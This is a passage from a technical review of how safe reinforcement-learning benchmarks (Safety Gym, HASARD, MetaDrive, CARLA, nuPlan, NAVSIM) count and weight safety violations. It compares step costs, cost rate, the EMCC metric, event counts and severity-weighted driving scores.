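where n_t is the number of neutral creatures killed and H is the agent's own health. Losing 25 health points costs as much as killing one creature. The agent starts with 100 points, so losing all of them costs as much as killing four. The formula ignores injuries to creatures that survive, and it charges the same for a creature with 10 health points as for one with 100. Tomilin and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.04, but the number is there for others to question or change.

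HASARD's limits depend less on severity. Its designers set the defaults by experiment, so that each task would be hard but leave some margin for error. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at moving enemies with neutral characters nearby. The default limit is 5, so an agent that kills an average of five neutral characters per one-minute episode counts as safe. HASARD also offers versions with hard constraints for settings that allow no margin for error. Lava in the ordinary version of Volcanic Venture takes one health point per step, so the cost depends on how long the agent stands in it, but in the hard-constraint version a single touch takes all of the agent's health and ends the episode.

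## Counting unsafe steps instead of unsafe events

Like the lava in Volcanic Venture, an unsafe condition in Safety Gym adds cost at every step while it lasts. Separate accidents affect the total cost only through the number of steps they last.

Suppose a robot slowly scrapes along a pillar for 20 steps and gets a cost of 20. A second robot drives into the pillar at full speed, bounces off after 2 steps of contact and gets a cost of 2. By default, the scrape counts as ten times as bad as the collision. Under the usual limit of 25 per episode, a policy that scrapes a pillar twice fails with a cost of 40, while a policy that has twelve full-speed collisions passes with a cost of 24.

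Counting cost at each step also favours faster movement through a hazard. A robot that crosses the centre of a hazard zone with a radius of 0.2 m incurs a cost of about 40 if it moves 1 cm per step, but only about 10 if it moves 4 cm per step. This is reasonable if the zone represents heat or radiation, because a shorter exposure does less harm, but if it represents a place where people are working, the faster robot is probably more dangerous.

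The total also depends on how long a step lasts. If a designer made the controller act twice as often, the same scrape would take 40 steps and add 40 to the total, so an unchanged limit of 25 would be twice as strict. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring safety in physical time. It simulates patients with sepsis, and some of its policies choose how long to wait before the next treatment decision, so a count of decisions would mean little. Its safety measure is the share of time that a patient's blood lactate stays below 4 mmol/L, which ranged from 88% to 97% for the policies in the main comparison. Duration is a sensible measure here because high lactate is an ongoing condition rather than a single event.

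### Cost rate

Episode cost describes a policy at one point in training. To describe a whole training run, Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, the average cost per training step. They call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their main reason for it is that the cost rate corresponds directly to safety outcomes, because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. When each step costs 0 or 1, though, a lower rate means fewer unsafe steps, and the number of unsafe events can still rise. An agent that replaced every 20-step scrape with nine 2-step collisions would lower its cost rate by 10%.

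Their second reason is that cost per step, unlike total cost, can be compared across runs of different lengths. They admit the comparison is imperfect when the lengths are very unequal, because a long run can dilute a bad start. A run with 50,000 unsafe steps in its first million has a cost rate of 0.05 at that point. If it continues to ten million steps without another violation, the rate falls to 0.005, although the early harm is the same.

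Ray and colleagues also wanted to count all cost, not only the part above the limit, since they assume that equal sums of costs usually carry equal risk. Finally, multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average episode cost over training, which can be compared with the limit d.

Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate does not measure stability. A training run in which every episode has a cost of 25 has a cost rate of 0.025, but so does a run that swings between stretches of episodes with a cost of 0 and equally long stretches with a cost of 50. They regard the unstable run as clearly less desirable.

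Several measures from 2026 can distinguish the steady run from the swinging one. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a new training method, reports the share of training epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit, and how many epochs the agent takes to get back under it. With a limit of 25, the steady run scores 0 on the first measure and the swinging run about 0.5. However, the first measure excludes the first 30% of training, when an agent knows least about what is unsafe.

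In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues add up only the cost above the limit, then divide by the length of training and by the limit. The steady run again scores 0 and the swinging run 0.5. Ray and colleagues rejected this kind of measure because it treats an episode cost of 24 as harmless. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) separately measures how often episodes exceed the limit and how far those episodes exceed it on average. The swinging run exceeds the limit in half its episodes, by an average of 25.

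A burst of violations can also follow a change in the environment. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to merge into traffic while the density, speed and aggressiveness of the other cars kept switching. He measured violations in short windows after each switch, because an average over the whole run would obscure a short burst.

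All of these measure stability better than the cost rate does. But the ones based on episode cost still count unsafe steps instead of unsafe events, so a run full of short, hard collisions still looks better than a run with a few long scrapes.

### The longest unbroken violation

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, examined how unsafe steps are grouped within an episode. They object that the usual total cost treats a few severe events like many mild ones, and illustrate this with two paths that have similar total costs. On one path the agent spends 8 consecutive steps inside a forbidden region, while on the other it never spends more than 3 in a row there.

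They consider the first path worse partly because a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones. They also argue that an agent that keeps entering and leaving the region collects data about where its edge is, while an agent deep inside learns little about it. Their metric is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

1. Choose a part of training to evaluate. Eckel and colleagues divide training into thirds, so that later behaviour cannot hide what happened early on.
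2. For each episode in that part, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. For each rollout, which is the batch of episodes collected between two updates of the policy, keep only the highest of these values.
4. From all the rollouts, keep only the highest values. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, this is the top 10%.
5. Average what remains.

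Steps 2 and 3 can be written as

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}$$

where D is a rollout, τ an episode in it, d_τ^max the longest run of unsafe steps in that episode and l_τ the episode's length. EMCC is the average of MCC_D over the rollouts kept in step 4. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.5 means that in the selected episodes the agent typically spent half the episode in a single violation.

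To test the metric, Eckel and colleagues built Circle2D, a small task on which agents train quickly and whose results are easy to plot. The agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden region and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre, which lies inside the region. The highest-reward position it can reach without incurring cost is at the end of a corridor on the far left side. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, each unsafe step costs 1, and the cost limit is 5.

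At level 0, the first of four levels, the region is solid, so trying to enter it fails and incurs a cost of 1. From level 1 on, the agent can walk straight through. Levels 2 and 3 add notches in the region's edge, where an agent can get fairly close to the centre without incurring any cost and then stop looking for the corridor.

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are on-policy, so they learn only from episodes the current policy has just produced. The other three build on SAC and are off-policy, so they also reuse stored experience. SAC-Lagrangian has the usual adjustable multiplier, SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a smoothed barrier function, and WCSAC constrains the worst half of episodes instead of the average. Each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

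The table gives the results for Circle2D-3, the hardest level.

| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Episode cost after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0 |
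| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC both have a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC is 0.20 and WCSAC's is 0.50. In a 50-step episode, these values correspond to 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, which the cost rate and the curve of average episode cost do not show.

The last column, however, shows that WCSAC's policies had almost no cost after training, while CPO's averaged 8.28 against a limit of 5. The three algorithms that ended above the limit have the three lowest EMCC values for the last third. TRPO-Lagrangian, which went straight through the forbidden region, has the lowest. That crossing takes about nine steps, or 0.18 of an episode, so a policy that takes the shortest route through the region in every episode gets an excellent score.

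Eckel and colleagues noticed this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. If EMCC is low and steady while the average cost stays above the limit, the agent has probably stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. EMCC therefore cannot rank algorithms by itself.

In SafetyPointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task with a limit of 25, the two measures rank SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in opposite order. SAC-Lagrangian had nearly twice the cost rate, 0.33 against 0.17, but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training, 0.21 against 0.58. It was in violation on a third of all training steps, but in shorter stretches. Which of the two was safer depends on the hazard. If the robot overheats outside the boundary and cools down whenever it returns, shorter stretches are better. If every moment outside carries the same chance of hitting someone, TRPO-Lagrangian was about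 twice as safe.

Part of the difference may also come from how the two algorithms collect data. In this task, TRPO-Lagrangian gathered 20 episodes per rollout and SAC-Lagrangian gathered one. Step 3 keeps the worst episode of each rollout, and the worst of 20 will usually be worse than a single one. After step 4, TRPO-Lagrangian's score is based on 0.5% of its episodes and SAC-Lagrangian's on 10%. This puts every on-policy algorithm in the study at a disadvantage. The result in SafetyPointCircle1 is therefore harder to trust, while CPO's low score in Circle2D-3 is more impressive, because CPO collected ten episodes per rollout there and WCSAC collected one.

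EMCC mostly fell during training for the on-policy algorithms, which fits the idea that early exploration is the most dangerous. One exception was TRPO-Lagrangian in SafetyPointGoal1, where EMCC rose from 0.34 to 0.39. The off-policy algorithms showed no clear trend. With three seeds, differences this small mean little, and Eckel and colleagues report that SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC varied strongly between seeds in Circle2D-2.

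### Episodes that end early

Cost accrues by the step, so an episode cut short by a fall or crash has less time to accumulate it. For example, a one-legged Hopper that exceeds its speed limit for 25 steps and then falls over at step 75 has an episode cost of 25, which meets the usual limit. The fall adds no cost because only speed counts. Another Hopper that speeds for 100 steps of a full 1,000-step episode fails with a cost of 100, even though it was speeding for a tenth of its running time, compared with a third for the first.

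Eckel and colleagues observed this effect in Safety-Gymnasium's Hopper task, the only task they used that can end early. At the start of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than SAC-LB, which made it look safer, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian did worse on EMCC, which divides by episode length, in the first third of training (0.85 against 0.76). They call the gap substantial, but it seems modest given three seeds and ten episodes per rollout against one.

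The cost rate also divides by the number of steps, so short episodes do not lower it in the same way. Over the whole run it was 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.73 for SAC-LB, so the early ranking did not last. The cost rate for the first third of the run would be the natural check on the EMCC result, but the published tables include only the full-run rate.

Ending episodes early can also distort what an agent learns. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars. The researchers first ended the episode at any collision, and the agent without their safety term collapsed to colliding in 100% of episodes. This is probably because most of the reward terms are penalties applied at every step, so an early crash avoids further penalties. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and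 deducted 0.2 for each step inside one. This fixed the collapse but brought back the other problem, since a fast pass through a pillar is now penalized less than a slow one.

### Do longer violations do more harm?

EMCC treats longer violations as more severe. For the two robots at the pillar, the longest run of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode is 0.02 of the episode for the scrape and 0.002 for the collision, so the scrape still counts as ten times as bad, as it does under the total cost. EMCC distinguishes one long violation from many short ones, but it doesn't measure how violent a single impact is.

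*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long different violations lasted in 22,500 simulated episodes of robot arms carrying out tabletop and kitchen tasks. The arms were controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each kind of violation, the paper measures the longest unbroken run in each episode where it occurred. The table shows the medians, in control steps of 0.05 seconds.

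| Violation | Tabletop tasks | Kitchen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact force above 200 N | 1 | 4 |
| Uninvolved object moved by more than 5 mm | 42 | 47 |
| Held object tilted by more than 15° | 24 | 57 |

If duration measured severity, moving a salt shaker by 6 mm would typically be about 40 times as bad as pressing on the table with a force of 200 N, about the weight of 20 kg. The shaker's violation usually lasts until the episode ends because nobody puts it back, so a nudge early in the episode counts for more than the same nudge near the end.

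Fan and colleagues also tested counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps. This removed 64% of the force violations in the tabletop tasks and 30% in the kitchen tasks, so a metric that gives little weight to short violations would give little weight to most of the hard contacts on the tabletop. Some of these contacts may be artefacts, since the simulator calculates contact once per step and its force readings for brief impacts are inaccurate. But real impacts are also brief, and there is no reason to think a more accurate simulator would make them last as long as violations from displaced objects.

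The premise holds better for harms that build up. A tilted cup keeps spilling, and a patient's organs suffer more the longer the blood pressure stays low. Eckel and colleagues had such cases in mind, presenting Circle2D as a simplified model of speeding and of zones that a cleaning robot must avoid. EMCC is also easy to compute, because it needs only the sequence of zeros and ones that benchmarks already produce. But that sequence doesn't include force or speed, so EMCC relies on duration as a proxy for severity, which is often a poor one for collisions.

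### Counting events

A benchmark could instead count each accident once, however long it lasts. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) define a collision event as an unbroken run of collision steps and report both events and steps. They tested existing agents that move through scanned buildings by following written directions, such as going downstairs and stopping by the kitchen table. In one of their two settings, an agent that hits an obstacle stops instead of sliding along it.

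Counting unsafe steps can rank agents differently from counting unsafe events. In that setting, an agent called CMA averaged 299.8 collision steps per episode, compared with 201.5 for another called StreamVLN, but CMA had only 3.63 collision events per episode and StreamVLN had 46.78. CMA mostly walked into something and kept pushing for about 83 steps at a time, while StreamVLN made many contacts of about four steps each. Someone worried about wear on the motors might therefore prefer StreamVLN, while CMA would be the better choice for limiting how often the robot hits the furniture.

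Counting events is also difficult because it requires deciding when one event ends and the next begins. Pham and colleagues added a guard that blocks risky forward moves and turns the agent away from obstacles. It cut CMA's collision steps by 98%, to 6.3 per episode, but raised its collision events from 3.63 to 5.78 because it broke long pushes into several short contacts. Across the agents, between 51% and 71% of the remaining events occurred within 12 actions of another one. After merging these, every agent had fewer events with the guard than without it. Whether the guard appears to reduce events therefore depends on the merging rule. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting steps and events together, which seems right, as either number alone would have misled readers here.

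A benchmark's event counts can also depend on how long an event lasts. *RT-Safe* (2026), which tests agents in a real-time simulated environment, takes its collision counts from the game engine's contact counters. Sustained contact can raise a counter repeatedly, and the benchmark applies no general waiting period before counting again, so one long scrape can count as several collisions.

The crudest count records only whether a violation occurred during the episode. This avoids the merging problem but hides repetition. In *SafeManip* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, most kinds of violation happened at most once per episode. Collisions were an exception. In the kitchen tasks, when a robot violated a safety requirement about contact, it did so an average of 3.1 to 4.5 times in that episode.

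Here is how these ways of counting treat the two robots at the pillar, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Measure | Slow scrape | Full-speed collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episode cost | 20 | 2 |
| Longest violation as a share of the episode | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Number of events | 1 | 1 |
| Was the episode unsafe? | Yes | Yes |

Counting events instead of steps stops a long scrape from counting more than a brief collision, but it counts the two equally. To rank the collision as worse, a measure needs to include some physical quantity. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) uses tilt angle in a task where a cart balances a pole. It reports the share of episodes in which the pole tilts past 9°, as well as how far the pole tilts beyond a safety margin, averaged over the episode. This average still depends on duration, so 10 steps at 5° beyond the margin count the same as 50 steps at 1°.

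*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of safe episodes, the cumulative excess and the largest single violation in 10,000 test episodes per method. A brief, severe event would barely change the first two figures but could determine the third.

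## Costs and scores in driving simulators

Collisions are easier to rank by severity on a road than among abstract objects such as gremlins and buttons. Hitting a pedestrian is worse than hitting a traffic cone, and hitting either at 50 km/h is worse than at 5 km/h. Driving simulators have the data to distinguish these cases, but MetaDrive's default costs make almost no use of it. MetaDrive is the most popular benchmark in recent work on safe driving, according to *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024). Some other driving benchmarks weight collisions by who is hit or who is at fault.

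### MetaDrive's cost function

MetaDrive's documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists a default cost of 1.0 each for hitting another vehicle, hitting a human, hitting an object such as a cone or warning triangle, and driving off the road. Users can change each value in the settings.

The page also prints the function that applies these values, as of version 0.4.3. At each step, it works as follows.

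1. Start with a cost of 0.
2. If the car is off the road, return the off-road cost.
3. Otherwise, if the car has hit a vehicle, return the vehicle cost.
4. Otherwise, if the car has hit an object, return the object cost.

The function has no test for humans, so hitting a pedestrian adds no cost by itself, and raising the human cost in the settings has no effect. MetaDrive's documentation for version 0.4.1.2 lists the same three tests, so the omission is not new. It looks like an oversight, and the description of the human cost also mistakenly repeats the text for vehicles.

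The cost function printed in MetaDrive's documentation is for MetaDriveEnv, the environment with computer-generated roads. The safety task builds on this environment and adds obstacles but no pedestrians, so the missing test for humans may rarely matter there. It would matter more in ScenarioEnv, which replays recorded traffic from real cities. The documentation describes ScenarioEnv's cost function as "almost the same" but doesn't print it. That function may test for humans, since ScenarioEnv's reward function does.

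MetaUrban, a simulator built on MetaDrive for sidewalk robots, seems to have inherited the problem. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists a human cost of 1.0, but the cost function it shows for one of the sidewalk environments has the same three tests as MetaDrive's, none of which covers collisions with humans. The reward function does deduct a penalty for hitting a human, so a robot that knocked someone over would lose reward but incur no cost.

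Because the first successful test decides the cost, a MetaDrive step can add the cost of only one kind of event. When all values are 1.0, the result is an ordinary indicator cost and the order of the tests makes no difference, but the order matters once a user adds severity weights. For example, if the vehicle cost is 10 and the off-road cost is 1, a car that swerves off the road and hits a parked vehicle in the same step gets a cost of 1, instead of the 10 it would get for hitting the vehicle while still on the road. To avoid this, the user has to reorder the tests or take the highest of the costs that apply.

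None of the tests involves speed, although the record that MetaDrive returns at each step includes the car's speed in km/h, along with the cost and separate flags for crashes with vehicles and objects. A researcher could report the speed at every crash with a few lines of code. The figure would be rough, because it is the car's own speed rather than its speed relative to whatever it hit, and it may be from just after the impact.

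Published descriptions of the cost also give different violations equal weight. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing training methods, defines the cost as 1 if the car collides or leaves the road and 0 otherwise. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains agents with a learned model of their surroundings, uses the same formula. *Long and Short-Term Constraints* adds 1 for hitting a vehicle, cone, roadblock or warning sign. In that paper's experiments, the car detects other objects through a simulated laser scanner that returns 30 distances. These distances don't identify the objects, so an agent trained with severity weights might have to infer from shape and movement whether it was about to hit a cone or a car.

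Users who change the cost values also need to check whether they are positive or negative. Sample code in MetaDrive's *Environments* sets the object cost to −5, puts a cone in front of the car and checks that hitting it returns −5. MetaDrive stores reward penalties as positive numbers and subtracts them, but its cost function returns the configured values unchanged. An agent trained with the sample setting could therefore lower its episode cost by driving into cones.

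### Driving on after a crash

In the ordinary MetaDriveEnv, crashing or leaving the road ends the episode. The episode cost is therefore 0 or 1, and its average is the share of episodes that end in one of the three violations. A cost limit of 0.1 would mean that at most one episode in ten may end in a violation.

The safety environment, SafeMetaDriveEnv, turns off this rule for crashes with vehicles and objects. According to MetaDrive's documentation, the developers wanted to study safety in extremely dangerous surroundings, and ending episodes too often would make training too hard to complete. The second reason is plausible because the highest obstacle setting puts 27 objects on the road in a sample map of five curved sections, and an untrained agent would seldom get past the first few.

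When the car is allowed to drive on, cost can build up step by step, as it does in Safety Gym. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds (five physics steps of 0.02 seconds). The documentation suggests that users can count the cars the agent hit by adding up the steps with a vehicle crash. This works only if each collision sets the crash flag for a single step. If the agent's car stayed in contact with another car for half a second and the flag stayed on throughout, the sum would be five, even though the agent hit only one car.

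Leaving the road still ends the episode, so it adds at most 1 to the episode cost and, like the Hopper's fall, prevents any later cost. A car that ran off the road at the first bend and finished with a cost of 1 would count as safer under the constraint than a car that completed the whole route but touched two cones, which would finish with a cost of at least 2.

The simulated car can also hit another vehicle at its top speed of 80 km/h and keep collecting reward, although few real cars could keep driving after such a crash. Safety Gym's robots can also keep collecting reward after a collision, but they are abstract enough that nobody would expect them to break.

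Published totals are hard to interpret for these reasons. In the MetaDrive experiments of *SafeDreamer*, the new method reached the destination in every episode with an average cost of 2.2, while PPO with reward shaping reached it in 72% of episodes with an average cost of 14.1. If leaving the road ended the episode, as it usually does, it added at most 1 to the average of 14.1, so most of that cost must have come from collisions. The averages do not show what the cars hit or how long each contact lasted. *SafeRL-Kit* also doubled the traffic density of the original task, so its costs cannot be compared with those in papers that kept the standard density.

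### Crash penalties in the reward

In MetaDrive's MetaDriveEnv, hitting a vehicle, hitting an object and leaving the road all give the same reward of −5. Reaching the destination gives +10, and progress along the lane gives about 1 per metre, so about five metres of driving offsets one penalty.

The main deterrent to crashing in the ordinary environment is the loss of all later reward, because a crash ends the episode. A car that crashes with 200 metres to go loses about 200 in progress reward and the bonus of 10. With 3 metres to go, it loses only 13 in total. The agent therefore loses far more reward by hitting a cone early in the route than by hitting another car near the end, and speed does not affect either loss.

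ScenarioEnv has a wider range of penalties, and some of their relative sizes are odd. The default penalty is 1 for hitting a vehicle, an object or a human, and also for touching a solid lane line or the sidewalk. The penalties replace each other instead of adding up, so a car that crosses a solid line and hits a pedestrian in the same step gets −1, the same as for crossing the line alone. If the car strays more than 4 metres from the recorded driver's path, it gets −5, five times the penalty for hitting a person, and the episode ends. The developers probably chose these numbers to make training work rather than to rank harms, but the numbers still affect what the agent learns.

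Some users have added their own weights. ALF, Horizon Robotics' training library, includes an optional extra penalty for MetaDrive that makes crashing into a vehicle worse than crashing into the edge of the road. The episode ends at the crash, so the penalty applies at most once per episode.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same weakness in driving rewards more generally: a minor bump at low speed can carry the same penalty as hitting pedestrians at high speed. The review describes rewards that set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and static obstacles, but cautions that collision damage is extremely difficult to calculate in real scenes. That is a good objection to using such a reward on a real road. It is weaker for a simulator, where the type of object and the speeds are known exactly, although somebody still has to decide how harm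 depends on them. (A later section covers costs based on injury risk.)

### CARLA: weights by who gets hit

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public Leaderboard that ranks driving systems by how well they complete set routes. The driving score for each route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty P that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the car breaks rules or hits things. Each type of infraction has a coefficient, which the developers set according to its severity. The Leaderboard has no separate cost signal with a limit.

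The formula has changed over time. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, every infraction multiplies P by a fixed factor, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps the same factors for collisions. The current version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, uses

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

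where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is the coefficient of that type. The table compares the two formulas for a route with a single infraction.

| Infraction | P in versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | P in version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static element | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
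| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The old and new CARLA formulas give nearly the same score for one infraction, but their scores diverge as infractions accumulate. CARLA's developers changed the formula to produce this divergence, because under the old one a system could score higher by stopping partway along the route.

Suppose a system hits ten vehicles, evenly spaced, over a full route. If it stops after a fifth of the route, it has two collisions and scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 under the old formula. If it finishes the route, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6. Under the new formula, it scores 20 / 2.4, or about 8.3, for stopping early and 100 / 8 = 12.5 for finishing.

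The new rule measures driving ability better, because a car that stops partway has not shown that it can drive the whole route. In this example, though, it is a worse measure of safety, because the system gains about four points by continuing and hitting eight more vehicles. Under the new formula, each additional collision also removes a smaller share of the remaining score. On a completed route, hitting one pedestrian lowers the score from 100 to 50, hitting a second lowers it to 33, and hitting a third lowers it to 25.

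The coefficients set how many infractions of one type equal one of another, as the severity weights discussed earlier do. Hitting one pedestrian counts as much as running four stop signs. Two collisions with static elements count for more than one with a pedestrian, since 2 × 0.60 is more than 1.0. On a completed route, a car that clips two signposts scores 45 and a car that runs over a pedestrian scores 50, a ranking few people would accept as a judgment of harm. The old factors gave the same order, with scores of 42 and 50.

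None of the three versions of the Leaderboard formula includes impact speed, so the score cannot distinguish a nudge from a fatal collision. Version 2.1 does grade one infraction by speed. A car that fails to keep up with nearby traffic gets a coefficient of up to 0.4, depending on how much slower it is.

### nuPlan and NAVSIM: weights by fault

A car can also be in a collision it could not have prevented. MetaDrive's documentation gives an example from replayed traffic. If the agent stops where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind follows its recording and hits the agent. The cost function does not test for fault, so the agent may get a cost for stopping.

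nuPlan, a benchmark from the company Motional for programs that plan a car's path, handles this by counting only certain collisions. The documentation of nuPlan (2023) sorts collisions into five classes and treats a collision as the planner's fault in three situations:

- the other road user or object was stationary;
- the front of the moving car hit something that was also moving;
- the two hit each other sideways while the car was not fully within one lane, for instance during a lane change.

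The score does not change if something hits the car from behind or while it is standing still. Sideways collisions do not affect the score either, if the car stayed within its lane. These rules are sensible for replayed traffic, but they do not reward a planner for defensive driving, such as braking gently enough for the car behind to react.

nuPlan then divides the at-fault collisions by what the car hit. The first group is vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians and cyclists, the second is vehicles, and the third is everything else, including traffic cones. A planner may have no collisions with the first two groups and one with an object. The number of collisions in each group determines a multiplier on the score for the scenario. A collision that lasts for several frames counts once, and nuPlan drops the other party from the evaluation afterwards.

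nuPlan even measures how hard each at-fault collision was. It calculates what the documentation calls the energy of the collision, based on the speed lost in the first frame, and displays the minimum, mean and maximum for each group. The unit is metres per second, so the number is really a change in speed. This is a useful measure of severity. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, uses the change in speed to grade crashes between vehicles on a scale from S0 to S3, and uses the vehicle's speed when it hits a pedestrian or cyclist. But in nuPlan the measurement only appears on the dashboard. The score depends on the number of collisions, so a planner that hits a pedestrian at walking pace gets the same multiplier as one that does so at 50 km/h.

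NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned paths on short recorded scenes, has a similar rule. Its collision multiplier is 1 if the planner causes no collision, ½ if it causes one with a static object such as a cone, and 0 if it causes any other collision, whether with a vehicle or a pedestrian. According to NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, version 2 multiplies together four such terms (for collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights), then multiplies the result by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities.

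If hitting somebody multiplies the score by 0, no amount of progress or comfort can make up for it in that scene. But the score can't fall below 0, and running a red light or leaving the drivable area also makes it 0, so a planner that has already done either loses no more points by hitting a pedestrian. nuPlan has the same problem at the edge of the road, since a scenario scores 0 if a corner of the car is more than 0.3 metres outside the drivable area in even one frame.

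Averaging NAVSIM scores over many scenes also brings back the trade-off between harms. If the scenes are otherwise alike, a planner that hits one cone in each of two scenes loses as much score as a planner that hits a pedestrian in one.

Version 2 of NAVSIM adds an exception that gives the planner a 1 on any of the four terms where the human driver in the recording scored 0, whatever the planner did. The developers give the example of a car that has to enter the oncoming lane briefly to pass an obstacle. The exception also applies to collisions. A human score of 0 for collisions probably comes from imprecise outlines around the cars more often than from a real crash, so the exception mostly removes false alarms, but it would also excuse a planner that really hit somebody in such a scene.

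SMARTS, a driving simulator from Huawei, separately measures collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, speeding, jerky movement and several other things, and combines these measures into a score. The settings of its scoring package have one entry for collisions and none for impact speed or what the car hit.

### A cone at 5 km/h and a pedestrian at 50 km/h

The table applies these rules to two events. In the first, the car touches a traffic cone at 5 km/h. In the second, it strikes a pedestrian with its front bumper at 50 km/h. The car has a hundred times as much kinetic energy in the second event. The CARLA rows assume that a cone counts as a static element, and every row assumes that nothing else goes wrong.

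| Rule | Cone at 5 km/h | Pedestrian at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetaDrive, cost function as printed | Cost of 1 per step with a crash flag | Cost of 0 |
| MetaDrive, costs as listed in the settings | Cost of 1 | Cost of 1 |
| MetaDrive, reward in ScenarioEnv | −1 | −1 |
| CARLA, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Score × 0.65 | Score × 0.50 |
| CARLA, version 2.1 | Score × 0.63 | Score × 0.50 |
| nuPlan | Within the allowance of one collision | Over the allowance of zero |
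| NAVSIM | Score × ½ | Score × 0 |

NAVSIM separates the two events most clearly, CARLA separates them only slightly, and MetaDrive's printed function ranks them in the wrong order. Swapping the speeds, so that the car hits the cone at 50 km/h and the pedestrian at 5 km/h, would not change any entry in the table.

### Training costs and evaluation scores

The rules in the table also differ in what researchers use them for. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) points out that MetaDrive's cost can be used to train an agent or to measure how safe a trained agent is. When the same cost is used for both, an error in its weights affects the agent's behaviour, and the safety score doesn't reveal the effect. For example, if the cost weights cones and cars equally, an agent that learned to treat them alike would still get a good safety score.

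The scores in CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM are for evaluation, and developers can train their systems however they like before submitting them. One of nuPlan's example planners learns by imitating recorded human drivers, and its training does not use the collision multiplier. A poorly weighted evaluation score may rank finished systems in the wrong order, but it does not directly affect how they are trained.

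Developers who want a high rank design their systems around a benchmark's score, even when the score isn't used in training. For example, CARLA's old scoring formula gave developers a reason to build cars that stopped early, before they could commit more infractions.

An evaluation score is easier to correct afterwards than a training cost. CARLA's results file lists collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and static elements separately for each route, so anyone who disagrees with the coefficients can recalculate the score from the same drives. MetaDrive's crash flags and Safety Gym's separate costs also allow recalculation, but the policy has already learned from the original weights.

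## How binary costs affect what agents learn

An indicator cost assigns the same cost to every unsafe outcome, from a graze to a violent collision, so training favours whichever of them earns the most reward. Some researchers still recommend indicator costs for training because they make limits easy to state, while others blame them for violations that remain after training.

### Limits stated as frequencies

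The main argument for indicators comes from *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training video game characters to behave as designers intend.

Roy and colleagues first tested the usual approach of subtracting penalties from the reward. In a small environment called Arena, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. Two further requirements were to stay out of lava and to avoid running low on energy, each 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes per requirement, which meant 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. With only the marker requirement, runs at every penalty size met it, and many also did well at the main task. With lava added, only 2 of the 49 runs met both requirements and did well at the main task. With all three requirements,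 none of the 343 runs did.

Their alternative gives each requirement its own constraint, with an indicator as the cost. If C is 1 when the character shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the expected discounted cost is

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t)\right] = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{behaviour occurs}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t$$

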